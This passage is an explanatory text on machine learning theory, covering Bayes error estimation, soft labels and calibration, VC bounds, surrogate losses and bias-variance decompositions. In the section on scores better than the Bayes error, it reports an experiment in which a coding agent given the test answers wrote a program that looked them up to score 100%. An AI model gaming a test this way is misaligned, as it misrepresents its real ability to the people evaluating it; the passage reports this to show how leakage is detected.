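Without enough data, this method can overestimate the Bayes error. Dai and colleagues tested it, and a variant with five neighbours, on 4,000 simulated cases, using half to classify the other half. The resulting intervals often lay entirely above the true Bayes error. With all eight qualities visible, peer-review memos have 19,683 possible combinations of categories, so 2,000 reference cases can match at most about a tenth of them. The nearest case often differs in a way that affects the outcome, which causes extra mistakes that the formula counts as irreducible. Every case also included eight irrelevant fields, such as the month of submission. Removing these fields lowered the estimates, but some intervals still missed the true value.

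The method overestimated the Bayes error most in the tasks where that error was lowest. Models that learned from 50 examples also fell furthest short of the best possible accuracy in those tasks. The method would therefore have made models look closer to their limit than they were, especially where they had the most room to improve.

### Why no estimator has a guaranteed rate

Antos, Devroye and Györfi proved in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation* (1999) that no method that learns from labelled examples and assumes nothing about the distribution can guarantee how fast its estimate approaches the Bayes error. For any such method and any rate of convergence to zero, however slow, there is a distribution on which the estimate's expected error is at least as large as that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

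Two distributions, each with ten billion equally likely inputs, illustrate why b is hard to measure. In the first, each input's label is set once by a coin toss and never changes, so a rule that assigned every input its label would never err, and b = 0. In the second, a new coin toss decides the label each time an input appears, so no rule can do better than guessing, and b = ½.

An engineer collects 1,000 examples from one of the two distributions. The chance that any input appears twice is about 1 in 20,000, and if none does, the data look like 1,000 different inputs with coin-toss labels in both cases. Any estimate a method returns will therefore be at least 25 points off for one of the distributions. Enough examples would include repeated inputs and show which distribution they came from, but a distribution with more inputs would bring the problem back.

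This shows that for each sample size there is a bad distribution. To get a single distribution that is bad at infinitely many sample sizes, we combine infinitely many such puzzles, each with a smaller share of the total probability than the one before. A coin toss decides whether each puzzle has permanent or fresh labels. For a puzzle with share s, this choice changes the Bayes error by s/2, so a method that can't tell which kind of labels the puzzle has will be off by at least s/4 about half the time. Any proposed rate shrinks towards zero, so at some sample size it is well below s/4, and we give the puzzle enough inputs that repeats are still rare at that size. The method then has a fixed chance of failing on each puzzle, and at least one sequence of coin tosses makes it fail on infinitely many.

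Estimates can still converge eventually, but the theorem rules out a general guarantee of how fast. Methods that do guarantee a rate must make assumptions. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reviews several such methods. One requires smooth probability densities that lie between two limits known to the user. Another uses a neural network to transform the data into normal distributions, for which the Bayes error can be computed. It depends on the network learning the distribution well, and it needs a lot of memory when inputs have many dimensions.

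### Averaging many people's labels

The theorem applies to data with one label per input. A soft label, which gives p itself, is much more informative. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the Bayes error by averaging the smaller of p and 1 − p over a sample of inputs. Each term lies between 0 and ½, so with 10,000 inputs the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. The calculation doesn't use the inputs, so this holds however complicated they are, and a hospital could use doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without storing any patient data.

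The true p is unknown for real inputs. Ishida and colleagues substitute the fraction of people who choose each label, which makes the estimate too low when few people label each input. Suppose three people label each message in the toy example, and each independently says "spam" with the probability for its group. If they all agree, the message contributes 0 to the estimate, and if they split, it contributes ⅓. Messages with p = 0.4 produce a split 72% of the time, so they contribute 0.24 on average instead of 0.4. Over the three groups, the estimate comes to 15.6% instead of 22%. Reducing this bias requires more labels per message, not more messages.

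Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias is always downward. It shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labels per input, if most inputs have a clear majority label, and in proportion to 1/√m if many have nearly even splits. For a set of 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the bound in the earlier paper allowed a bias of 0.557, which is useless because a Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. The new bound is 0.00276, or about 0.28 percentage points, which is still more than five times the error rate of the best network on those images.

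Ishida and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They regrouped the categories into two classes in four different ways and took soft labels from CIFAR-10H, for which around 50 people labelled each test image. In all four cases, the estimated Bayes error was higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network. With animals as one class, the network's error was 0.05%, or five mistakes in 10,000 images.

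No model's true error can be lower than the Bayes error, so Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had overfitted the test set. They replaced test images that nearly duplicated training images, and the error rose slightly. On a newly collected test set, the error rose much more but stayed below the estimated Bayes error.

The difference between the two sets of labels explained the rest. CIFAR-10's photographs came from internet searches for the name of each category. They were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and people then removed the wrong ones. The original labels therefore carry information from the search, while the CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten categories. Their uncertainty about blurry pictures raised the estimate. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H answers, its error was about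 equal to the estimate or slightly above it. The estimate was reasonable for predicting what a person would say about a shrunken image, which is harder than predicting the original label.

For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, they avoided the mismatch by collecting several new labels per image and using them both to estimate the Bayes error and to score a network. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48% and the network's error was 3.85%, so a better model could remove about 0.4 percentage points.

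### Correcting distorted soft labels

Often the only soft labels available are distorted, such as a doctor's overconfident guesses. Ushio and colleagues show how to correct them if they rank the inputs correctly and each input also has one ordinary label drawn from the true distribution. The method, called isotonic calibration, sorts the inputs by soft label and replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the ordinary labels in squared error. The average of each input's smaller class probability then converges to the Bayes error, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/3).

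A calibrated forecast can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. A forecast is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. Suppose two classes are equally common and the inputs separate them perfectly. A forecast that gives every input a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it yields an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero. In one of Ushio and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, a calibration method that sorts examples into 25 bins gave an estimate well above a trained network's actual error.

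One study compares methods for estimating the Bayes error on real data, where the true value is unknown, with a check from Renggli and colleagues (2021). The check is to flip labels at a known rate and see whether each estimate changes as the label-flip formula predicts. If a network achieves 0.05% error, the Bayes error is between 0 and 0.05%, and after 10% of labels are flipped at random it must be between 10% and 10.04%. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most of the datasets. The check can expose a bad estimator, but its upper limit is valid only if the network's test error is accurate.

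Ishida and colleagues also applied soft labels to decisions at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, using reviewers' average scores. After calibrating the scores against the final decisions, they estimated a Bayes error of 6.8% for 2017, 9.6% for 2022 and 8.0% for 2023. These figures measure how predictable the decisions are from the scores. Ushio and colleagues describe this quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one, but the labels are the conference's decisions, which may themselves be wrong. If two papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance, a model that read the papers might have a lower error.

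### When each input has only three labels

Few datasets have fifty labels per input. GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 texts labelled with emotions, has an average of 3.4 annotators per text. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) asked how much of a classifier's error on this dataset is irreducible. With the emotions merged into seven categories, a publicly available classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. When there are more than two possible labels, the lowest possible error at an input is one minus the probability of the most likely label, so the calculation is much the same as before.

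The estimated irreducible share of the classifier's error depended almost entirely on the estimator. It was about 52% using the raw fractions of annotators, and between 90% and 103% using two methods that correct for the small number of labels. It fell to about 38% when Inoshita instead assumed that some disagreement was carelessness, removed it and made no correction for the small number of labels. An engineer could conclude that a better model would remove either over 60% of the mistakes or none of them, depending on the estimator.

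A share above 100% is impossible for the true Bayes error, so at least one of the estimates is too high. Inoshita claims only what holds under every combination, that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. That figure applies only to these annotators, instructions and list of emotions. There are also too few labels per text to fully distinguish careless annotators from ambiguous texts.

### Scores better than the Bayes error

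A model's test error can come out below the supposed Bayes error because of luck, a wrong estimate of the Bayes error, or access to the test answers. In the CIFAR-10 case, the main cause was the wrong estimate. When the Bayes error is known exactly, only luck and access to the test answers remain as explanations, and the probability of getting such a low error by luck is easy to calculate.

Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent 50 credit memos with their outcomes, plus a file with the 500 test memos and their answers, and told it to maximise its accuracy on the test set. In one run the agent wrote a program that looked up each memo in the file and returned the recorded outcome. It scored 100%, although the best possible rule would be right only 97.5% of the time on average. A rule without access to the answers would have at most about a 3 in a million chance of getting all 500 right.

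The program's expected accuracy was 96.1% when scored against the exact probabilities, below the best possible. Its accuracy on the recorded outcomes fell to 83.8% without the answer file.

The same reasoning can help protect ordinary benchmarks from leaked answers. Their questions usually have definite answers, so their Bayes error is near zero. According to Dai and colleagues, *CapBencher*, which Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane published in 2026, raises it on purpose by recording one of several valid answers at random. If each question had four equally good answers, a model that understood the task perfectly would match the recorded one only 25% of the time. A model that scored 60% must have seen the recorded answers, perhaps in its training data. A score below 25% doesn't rule out leakage, because a weak model could use leaked answers to climb from 10% to 20%.

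## What do the model class and the sample size each cost?

A model's excess risk depends mainly on the model class and the sample size. Nobody can calculate the parts of excess risk for real data, so theorists prove bounds on how large each part can get and how fast it shrinks.

### A class that is too small

A bank wants to flag suspicious card payments. It has two yes-or-no inputs: whether the card is abroad (x₁) and whether the owner's phone is abroad (x₂). Suppose a payment is suspicious exactly when one is abroad and the other is at home, a pattern called exclusive-or. Suppose also that the four combinations are equally common. The inputs determine whether a payment is suspicious, so the Bayes error is zero.

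Suppose the model class contains only linear rules, which flag a payment if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. On a plot of the two inputs, such a rule draws a straight line and flags everything on one side of it. To get all four combinations right, it would need

- b ≤ 0 (both at home)
- w₁ + b > 0 (only the card abroad)
- w₂ + b > 0 (only the phone abroad)
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (both abroad)

Adding the top and bottom lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no weights satisfy all four. The best linear rules get three combinations right, for example by flagging every payment where the card, the phone or both are abroad. The approximation error is therefore 25 percentage points, and more training data would not reduce it.

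The bank could switch to a richer class, such as a small neural network. It could also keep linear rules and replace the two inputs with one that records whether the card and the phone are in different places. A linear rule on that input can only flag every payment, no payments, those where the places differ, or those where they match. The class then has four rules instead of 14, yet the approximation error falls to zero.

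The new input contains no information that the old ones lacked. It helps because someone at the bank knew what fraud looks like. If payments were suspicious whenever the card was abroad, one of the original linear rules would be perfect, and the new input alone would have a Bayes error of 50%, no better than guessing.

### Universal approximation

A neural network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of its hidden nodes' outputs. Each node takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed function, traditionally an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. George Cybenko proved in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function* (1989) that, with enough nodes, such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded cube of inputs as closely as desired. Results like this are called universal approximation theorems. According to Jiao and colleagues, networks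 can do this with any continuous node function that isn't a polynomial.

With one input, a node with very large weights outputs almost a step from 0 to 1, and a sum of small steps makes a staircase that can follow any continuous curve.

The theorem implies that widening a network can bring its approximation error as close to zero as desired, at least when the target is continuous. But it doesn't establish how many nodes that takes, whether training will find the right weights, or how many examples are needed. A lookup table that divides the inputs into small enough cells can also approximate any continuous function, but that doesn't show that lookup tables learn well.

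Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, showed that a network with k hidden nodes can approximate functions that don't oscillate too much with a squared error of at most a constant divided by k. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes ten times as many nodes, however many inputs there are.

Older methods, such as polynomials and splines, add up a fixed set of functions and adjust only their weights. Barron proved that with k fixed functions and q inputs, no such method can guarantee a squared error of smaller order than (1/k)^(2/q) for the same class of targets. With 20 inputs, cutting that error to a tenth takes ten billion times as many functions. This is an example of the curse of dimensionality, in which the resources a problem requires grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The number of waves of the same frequency pointing in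 different directions also grows exponentially, and a fixed set that omits some of them will poorly approximate targets built from the missing waves. A network can adjust the directions of its nodes to fit the target.

Barron's result has two limits. The constant depends on how much the target oscillates and can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although Barron lists many functions for which it grows only moderately. Barron also knew of no training method that provably finds such networks in a reasonable time. If the target is known only to be smooth, the curse of dimensionality returns, and the guarantee that Jiao and colleagues report for deep networks is an error of order p^(−s/q), where p is the number of parameters and s is the number of derivatives the target has. To avoid the curse, the target needs more specific structure that the model class can exploit.

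### How many examples for a finite class?

The estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true risk in the class, so it is enough to show that all the gaps are probably small at once. *Understanding Machine Learning* does this in two steps for a class of M models and a loss between 0 and 1.

The first step is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent draws can stray from its expected value. For one model fixed in advance,

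P(gap > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The second step is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the M models has a gap above t is therefore at most 2M exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ, solving for t and doubling it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

estimation error ≤ √(2 ln(2M/δ) / n)

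For a million models and 95% confidence, 2M/δ is 40 million, and its natural logarithm is about 17.5. The bound is then √(35/1,000) ≈ 0.19 with 1,000 examples and about 0.06 with 10,000. Guaranteeing an estimation error of at most one percentage point would take about 350,000 examples.

The number of models affects the bound only weakly because it enters through a logarithm. With 1,000 examples, going from a million models to a trillion raises the bound only from 0.19 to 0.25. The sample size enters through a square root, so ten times as many examples shrink the bound by a factor of about 3.2.

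The union bound is loose because it adds the failure probabilities as if no two failures ever coincided. For the 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers described earlier, it puts the chance that at least one gets all ten examples right at no more than 98%, when the true chance is 62%. The bound is far looser when the models resemble one another, as they do in real classes, because it counts a million nearly identical models as a million separate chances to fail, even though they go wrong together.

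In theory, a class with adjustable weights contains infinitely many models. *Understanding Machine Learning* suggests a crude fix based on the fact that a computer stores each weight in 64 bits, so a class with 1,000 weights contains at most 2^64,000 models. The formula then requires about 9 million examples to guarantee an estimation error below 10 points. Storing the weights in 32 bits would halve that number, though it would hardly change what the model can do.

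### VC dimension

A better measure counts the ways a class can label a given set of points. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "answer 1 if x is below a", one for every number a. But on 1,000 training examples with different values of x, they can produce only 1,001 different labellings, because the labelling depends only on how many of those values are below a.

A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Some examples:

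- The threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't answer 0 for a smaller number and 1 for a larger one.
- Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.
- Upright rectangles in the plane have a VC dimension of 4. Given five points, pick a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest. Any rectangle containing those must contain the remaining point too.
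- Linear rules on two inputs have a VC dimension of 3. The card example shows one labelling of four points that they can't produce, and every other set of four has one as well.

The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. A class that labels x by whether sin(θx) is positive has one parameter, θ, and an infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can fit any labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

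A class with VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways when n > d + 1, where e ≈ 2.718. For linear rules on two inputs and 1,000 examples, that is at most about 740 million of the 2^1,000 possible labellings. An infinite class therefore behaves much like a finite one, and a version of the union bound applies again.

*Understanding Machine Learning* gives the resulting rates for the 0-1 loss. With high probability, the estimation error is at most of order

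√(d/n)

for every distribution, and no learning method can guarantee a better order for all of them. If some model in the class makes no errors at all, the rate improves to about

d/n

apart from a factor of log n. Reducing the estimation error from 10 points to 1 takes about 100 times as many examples at the slow rate and about ten times as many at the fast one.

The fast rate is possible when a perfect model exists because a single mistake then rules a model out. A model with a true error of ε gets n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). With a million candidates and 1,000 examples, the union bound then guarantees with 95% confidence that every model that makes no mistakes on the examples has a true error below 1.7%, compared with 19% from the general formula. Without a perfect model, the learner has to compare imperfect models by their error counts, which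 is like telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one and can take thousands of examples.

Rates between 1/√n and 1/n are also possible. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) describes a low-noise condition, due to Mammen and Tsybakov, under which inputs whose label is nearly a coin toss are rare. Suppose every kind of message is at least 70% spam or at least 70% legitimate. A filter whose risk is one point above the Bayes error can then disagree with the best rule on at most 2.5% of messages, since each disagreement raises the chance of error on that message by at least 0.4. The measured difference between the two rules' error rates therefore depends on few messages and is less noisy. If the class also contains the best possible rule, the rate can be as fast as 1/n even though the Bayes error isn't zero. The exponent α, between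 ½ and 1, represented this range of rates in Bottou and Bousquet's comparison of optimizers.

### Why some restriction is necessary

An engineer might hope to avoid approximation error altogether by searching every possible function. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out as a general strategy.

Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely inputs, each with a fixed binary label, and the learner sees 1,000 examples. At least 1,000 inputs never appear in training. For each unseen input, half of the label assignments that fit the training data contradict the learner's answer. Averaged over all assignments, the learner therefore gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is at least 25% of all inputs. At least one assignment must give an error rate this high. A learner that always returned the correct rule for that assignment would make no errors, even without any data.

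*Understanding Machine Learning* proves that for any learning method and any sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some function solves perfectly but on which the method has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an error rate of 12.5% or more. The proof also works for a restricted class that can shatter twice as many points as there are examples. So if a class's VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough to guarantee a small estimation error for every distribution.

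The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about the task, but it doesn't show which one to choose. The assumption doesn't have to be an explicit limit on the class. Nagler notes that an algorithm can also avoid overfitting by picking a good function from among the many that fit the data. The theorem doesn't imply that all learning methods are equally good, because the bad task in the proof depends on the method and the sample size. Most of the label assignments in the average also have no pattern at all, and real tasks aren't drawn evenly from such assignments.

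### Choosing the class for a given sample

With a fixed number of examples, a larger class lowers the approximation error and usually raises the estimation error, as with Rosenberg's decision trees. MLweb's *Estimation versus approximation error* concludes that a class containing the best possible model can therefore do worse than a smaller class without it.

Barron's bounds show how the balance moves. For a network with k nodes and q inputs trained on n examples, the total squared error is at most a constant times

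C²/k + (kq/n) log n

where C measures how much the target oscillates. The first term limits the approximation error and the second the estimation error. The sum is smallest when k is about C√(n/(q log n)). With four times as many examples, the best number of nodes roughly doubles and the bound roughly halves. An engineer who collects much more data and keeps the old model is therefore leaving some of the benefit unused.

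Nobody knows C in advance, so the data have to guide the choice. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation. The engineer arranges classes from small to large, finds the lowest training error in each, adds a penalty equal to the largest gap the theory allows for that class, and picks the smallest total. In this made-up example, the penalties come from the finite-class formula with 95% confidence shared among three classes:

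| Models in the class | Lowest training error | Total with 10,000 examples | Total with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 + 2.2 = 22.2% | 20 + 0.7 = 20.7% |
| 10⁶ | 14% | 14 + 3.0 = 17.0% | 14 + 1.0 = 15.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 13% | 13 + 5.5 = 18.5% | 13 + 1.7 = 14.7% |

The method picks the middle class with 10,000 examples and the largest class with 100,000, assuming the training errors stay the same. Choosing by training error alone would give the largest class at both sample sizes.

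Regularisation does something similar without a list of classes, by adding a penalty to the training loss, most often a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. For linear models with a convex loss, each value of λ has the same effect as some limit on the size of the weights, so a larger λ means a smaller class. Barron proved in the 1994 paper that penalising complexity can also set the number of nodes in a network, with an error bound of the same order as if C had been known.

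Engineers usually choose λ, or the depth of a tree, on a validation set, because the theoretical penalties are too large to be useful. This is empirical risk minimisation over a very small class, so the finite-class formula applies. With 50 versions and 10,000 validation examples, the version with the lowest validation error has a true error within 3.9 percentage points of the lowest among the 50, with 95% confidence.

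### Training on one loss and judging by another

So far, the model has minimised the same loss the engineer uses to judge it, but most classifiers minimise a substitute that is easier to minimise, such as the log loss. Bartlett and colleagues therefore add the error from using a substitute loss to the approximation and estimation errors.

Suppose a model gives each input a score and predicts spam if the score is positive. Under the log loss, a score of zero means a 50% probability of spam. For a message that is 70% likely to be spam, the lowest possible expected log loss is 0.611, the entropy of its label. If the model predicts "not spam", its expected loss is at least 0.693, the loss of a 50% forecast. Predicting "not spam" therefore adds at least 0.082 to the expected log loss and raises the error rate on that message from 30% to 70%. If the model's total log loss is close to the minimum,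 it can't make this mistake on many such messages.

Bartlett and colleagues turn this into a general inequality:

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess substitute loss

The function ψ depends only on the substitute loss. They calculate it for several losses, and their formula also gives it for the log loss. In the table, H is the entropy and m is the score multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the true label, so m is positive when the prediction is right.

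| Substitute loss | ψ(θ) | Highest excess error rate when the excess loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | θ | 1 point |
| Truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 10 points |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14 points |
| Log loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)) | ln 2 − H((1 + θ)/2) | 14 points |

These figures don't show that the hinge loss is the best choice, since an excess of 0.01 may be harder to reach with one loss than with another. The 14 points are a worst case, in which every input is about 57% likely to have one label and the model predicts the other by a very small margin. Such inputs are rare under the low-noise condition, and the bound improves for the other three losses.

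The inequality is useful only if ψ is positive whenever the excess error rate is positive. For a convex loss, this holds exactly when the loss is differentiable at m = 0 with a negative slope. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that fails because it has a kink at zero, a loss equal to e^(−2m) for negative m and e^(−m) for positive m. Its best score is zero for every input whose chance of being spam is between one third and two thirds. Even with unlimited data, a model trained on this loss couldn't distinguish a message with a 40% chance of being spam from one with a 60% chance.

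A good substitute loss can still mislead if the model class is too small. Suppose 90% of payments are for $1 and legitimate, and 10% are for $100 and fraudulent. The model's score for "legitimate" is a single weight times the amount, so it must classify all payments as legitimate (10% errors) or all as fraudulent (90% errors). Minimizing the log loss leads to classifying them all as fraudulent. A positive weight would give a $100 payment a score 100 times as high as a $1 payment, and the penalty for confidently misclassifying the few large payments would outweigh the benefit of classifying the small ones correctly. Adding a constant to the score would let the model separate the two kinds perfectly.

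The substitute loss did harm here only because the class couldn't come close to the lowest possible log loss, so the inequality guaranteed little about the error rate. An engineer who measures everything in error rates would count the extra error as optimization error, since training didn't return the model with the fewest training mistakes.

### How tight are the bounds?

Bounds like these are usually far above the error that engineers measure. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves one version of the VC bound in full. For linear rules on two inputs, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it limits the gap between training error and true risk to 1.33, which is uninformative because error rates can't differ by more than 1. The book notes that a sharper analysis gives a tighter bound, but sharper bounds are often loose too. Rosenberg's depth-8 trees have a VC dimension of at least 256,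 since they can cut one coordinate into 256 intervals and label each freely. With 1,024 examples, √(d/n) is at least 0.5 before multiplying by any constant, while Rosenberg measured a remaining excess risk of 0.061.

The bounds are loose mostly because they have to limit the gap for the worst distribution and for every model in the class, including terrible ones that training would never return. For a single finished model and 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 1.4 points. Bounds based on counting parameters become meaningless for large neural networks with many more parameters than examples. Jiao and colleagues describe alternatives that depend on the size of the weights instead. Whether the trade-off itself still holds in such networks is a separate question.

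The rates at which the bounds shrink can be more accurate than the bounds themselves. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 examples should divide the estimation error by √8, or about 2.8, at the slow rate and by 8 at the fast one. The measured excess for Rosenberg's depth-8 trees fell from 0.061 to 0.019, a factor of 3.2. That is close to the slow rate, as expected with 10% label noise and a boundary the trees can't match exactly, although the figures include some optimization error. An engineer can better predict how much extra data will help by measuring a few points on the learning curve than by calculating a bound.

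## Is this the same as bias and variance, or as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty?

Brown and Ali quote more than a dozen texts, including a popular online textbook, that equate or nearly equate bias with approximation error and variance with estimation error. The terms are interchangeable for linear regression by least squares. For other methods, the two ways of splitting the error can differ so much that they lead to opposite remedies.

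### Bias, variance and noise

The bias-variance split describes a training method, not a single trained model. It averages over the training sets of a given size that the engineer might have collected, and over any random choices during training, such as a network's starting weights.

Take the squared loss and a single input x. The best possible prediction, f_Bayes(x), is the average outcome for that input. Let f_avg(x) be the average of the predictions that the trained models from all those training sets would make. The error of one trained model, f_out, then has three pieces:

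Y − f_out(x) = [Y − f_Bayes(x)] + [f_Bayes(x) − f_avg(x)] + [f_avg(x) − f_out(x)]

Now square both sides and average over new outcomes and training sets. The products of different pieces average to zero, because Y equals f_Bayes(x) on average, f_out(x) equals f_avg(x) on average, and the new outcome doesn't depend on the training set. Only the squares remain:

E[(Y − f_out(x))²] = E[(Y − f_Bayes(x))²] + (f_Bayes(x) − f_avg(x))² + E[(f_out(x) − f_avg(x))²]

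The terms on the right are the noise, the bias and the variance, in that order. Some authors call the middle term the squared bias. Suppose the outcomes for an input average 10 with a variance of 1, and three equally likely training sets give predictions of 7, 8 and 9. The average prediction is 8, so the bias is (10 − 8)² = 4, the variance is 2/3 and the expected squared error is 1 + 4 + 2/3, or about 5.7.

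The noise, averaged over all inputs, is the Bayes risk under the squared loss. The bias and the variance match the approximation and estimation errors less neatly, because the formula uses the average model instead of the best-in-class model.

### How the two splits fit together

Brown and Ali connect the two splits by comparing the risks of all five models. The average model is the same whatever the training set, so it has no variance, and its risk is just the noise plus the bias. The bias is therefore R(f_avg) − R(f_Bayes), and the variance is the expected risk of f_out minus R(f_avg). Inserting the best-in-class model and the empirical risk minimiser gives four differences in risk, averaged over training sets:

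| Difference in risk | Name | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Best-in-class model minus best possible model | Approximation error | Bias |
| Average model minus best-in-class model | Estimation bias | Bias |
| Empirical risk minimiser minus average model | Estimation variance | Variance |
| Model that training returned minus empirical risk minimiser | Optimization error | Variance |

The estimation bias and the estimation variance add up to the expected estimation error, so estimation error contributes to both bias and variance.

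Ordinary least squares has no optimization error, because a formula gives the weights that minimise the training error. If the true relation is linear or every training set has the same inputs, the fitted weights also equal the best weights on average. The average model is then the best-in-class model, so the estimation bias is zero, the bias equals the approximation error, and the variance equals the estimation error. Brown and Ali state this for least squares in general, but if the relation is curved and the inputs vary between training sets, the average fitted line can differ slightly from the best one.

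A penalty on large weights already breaks the match. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x plus noise, and the squares of the training inputs add up to 100. With a penalty of λ = 25, the fitted weight averages 2 × 100/125 = 1.6. If x² averages 1, the bias is 0.4² = 0.16, although the class of straight lines contains the true relation and its approximation error is zero. An engineer who read the bias as a sign that straight lines were too simple would look for a richer class, when a smaller penalty would do. (As with early stopping, one could also describe the penalty as a smaller class, and then the 0.16 would be approximation error.)

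### When the average model is outside the class

The estimation bias can also be negative, which makes the bias smaller than the approximation error. Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, which predict one number below a threshold and another above it. They average two stumps with thresholds at 1.6 and 2.1, so the average takes one value below 1.6, another between the thresholds and a third above 2.1. No single stump can take three values, so the average lies outside the class and can have a lower risk than any stump in it.

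In an extreme case, the bias disappears. Suppose deliveries run 0, 1 and 2 hours late on average in light, medium and heavy traffic. The three kinds of traffic are equally common, and delays are scattered symmetrically around their averages. Every rule in the model class predicts 0 hours up to some level of traffic and 2 hours above it. The two best rules differ only in medium traffic, where one predicts 0 hours and the other 2. Both are an hour off the average there, so the approximation error is 1/3.

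With plenty of data, the empirical risk minimiser is always one of these two rules, depending on whether the medium-traffic deliveries in the sample averaged more or less than an hour late. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average model predicts 0, 1 and 2 hours, which is exactly right.

| Approximation-estimation split | | Bias-variance split | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 1/3 | Bias | 0 |
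| Estimation error | 0 | Variance | 1/3 |

More data would not reduce the error, because training already returns a best-in-class rule. An engineer who looked only at the bias and variance would wrongly conclude that the class was rich enough and that more data would help. The engineer needs either rules that can predict a third value or an average of several rules trained on different samples. If the stumps could learn their two outputs in addition to the threshold, the effect would be weaker but still large, with an approximation error of 0.167 and a bias of 0.042.

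Low bias therefore shows that the average of many models from this training method would predict well, but the class may not contain a single model that would. It does contain one if averaging members of the class always gives another member, because the average model then can't beat the best model in the class. Linear models have this property. Brown and Ali prove the same for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression with log loss, if the averaging suits the loss. Decision trees of limited depth and neural networks of a fixed size don't have the property.

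Brown and Ali also tested this with decision trees. They simulated 1,000 training sets of 100 points each from y = x + 5 sin(2x), with x between 0 and 15, and added noise with a standard deviation of 3. Beyond depth 6, the trees had zero bias but still had positive approximation error.

The experiment probably overstates that approximation error. Brown and Ali took the best of the 1,000 fitted trees as the best-in-class model, but each tree was fitted to only 100 noisy points. A depth-7 tree can cut the range into 128 equal intervals. With the correct average in each interval, its squared error would exceed the noise variance of 9 by only about 0.06. So depth-7 trees are flexible enough for this task, but it is hard to find one that accurate with 100 points. The delivery example avoids this problem because its best-in-class rules are known exactly.

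Bias and variance also don't have to trade off. Geman and colleagues wrote that low bias comes with high variance, but Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, measured both falling as neural networks grew wider.

### Why error rates have no clean split

The approximation-estimation split works for any loss, but the bias-variance split doesn't work for the 0-1 loss. Suppose 60% of the models trained on different training sets would mark a message as spam. The natural central prediction is the majority's answer, "spam".

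- If the message is spam, the models err 40% of the time and the central prediction is right. The bias is 0, so the variance has to be 0.4.
- If the message is legitimate, the models err 60% of the time and the central prediction is wrong. The bias is 1, so the variance has to be −0.4.

Variance is supposed to measure how much the models differ from one another, regardless of the true label, but here the same set of models needs a different variance for each label. Choosing "not spam" as the central prediction doesn't help, because the variance would then have to be −0.6 or 0.6, depending on the label. Where most models are wrong, disagreement among them lowers the average error rate.

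Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, settled which losses allow a clean split, a question Brown and Ali had left open. Among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences and versions of them with transformed variables allow it. Squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are Bregman divergences, but absolute error belongs to neither group.

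The log loss differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the model, so it can be split too. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a derivation of a few lines for all Bregman divergences. The way to average the models depends on the loss. For the log loss, it is to average the logarithms of the odds. If two models give spam probabilities of 50% and 90%, their odds are 1 and 9, and averaging the logarithms gives odds of 3, or a probability of 75%. Averaging the probabilities directly would give 70%.

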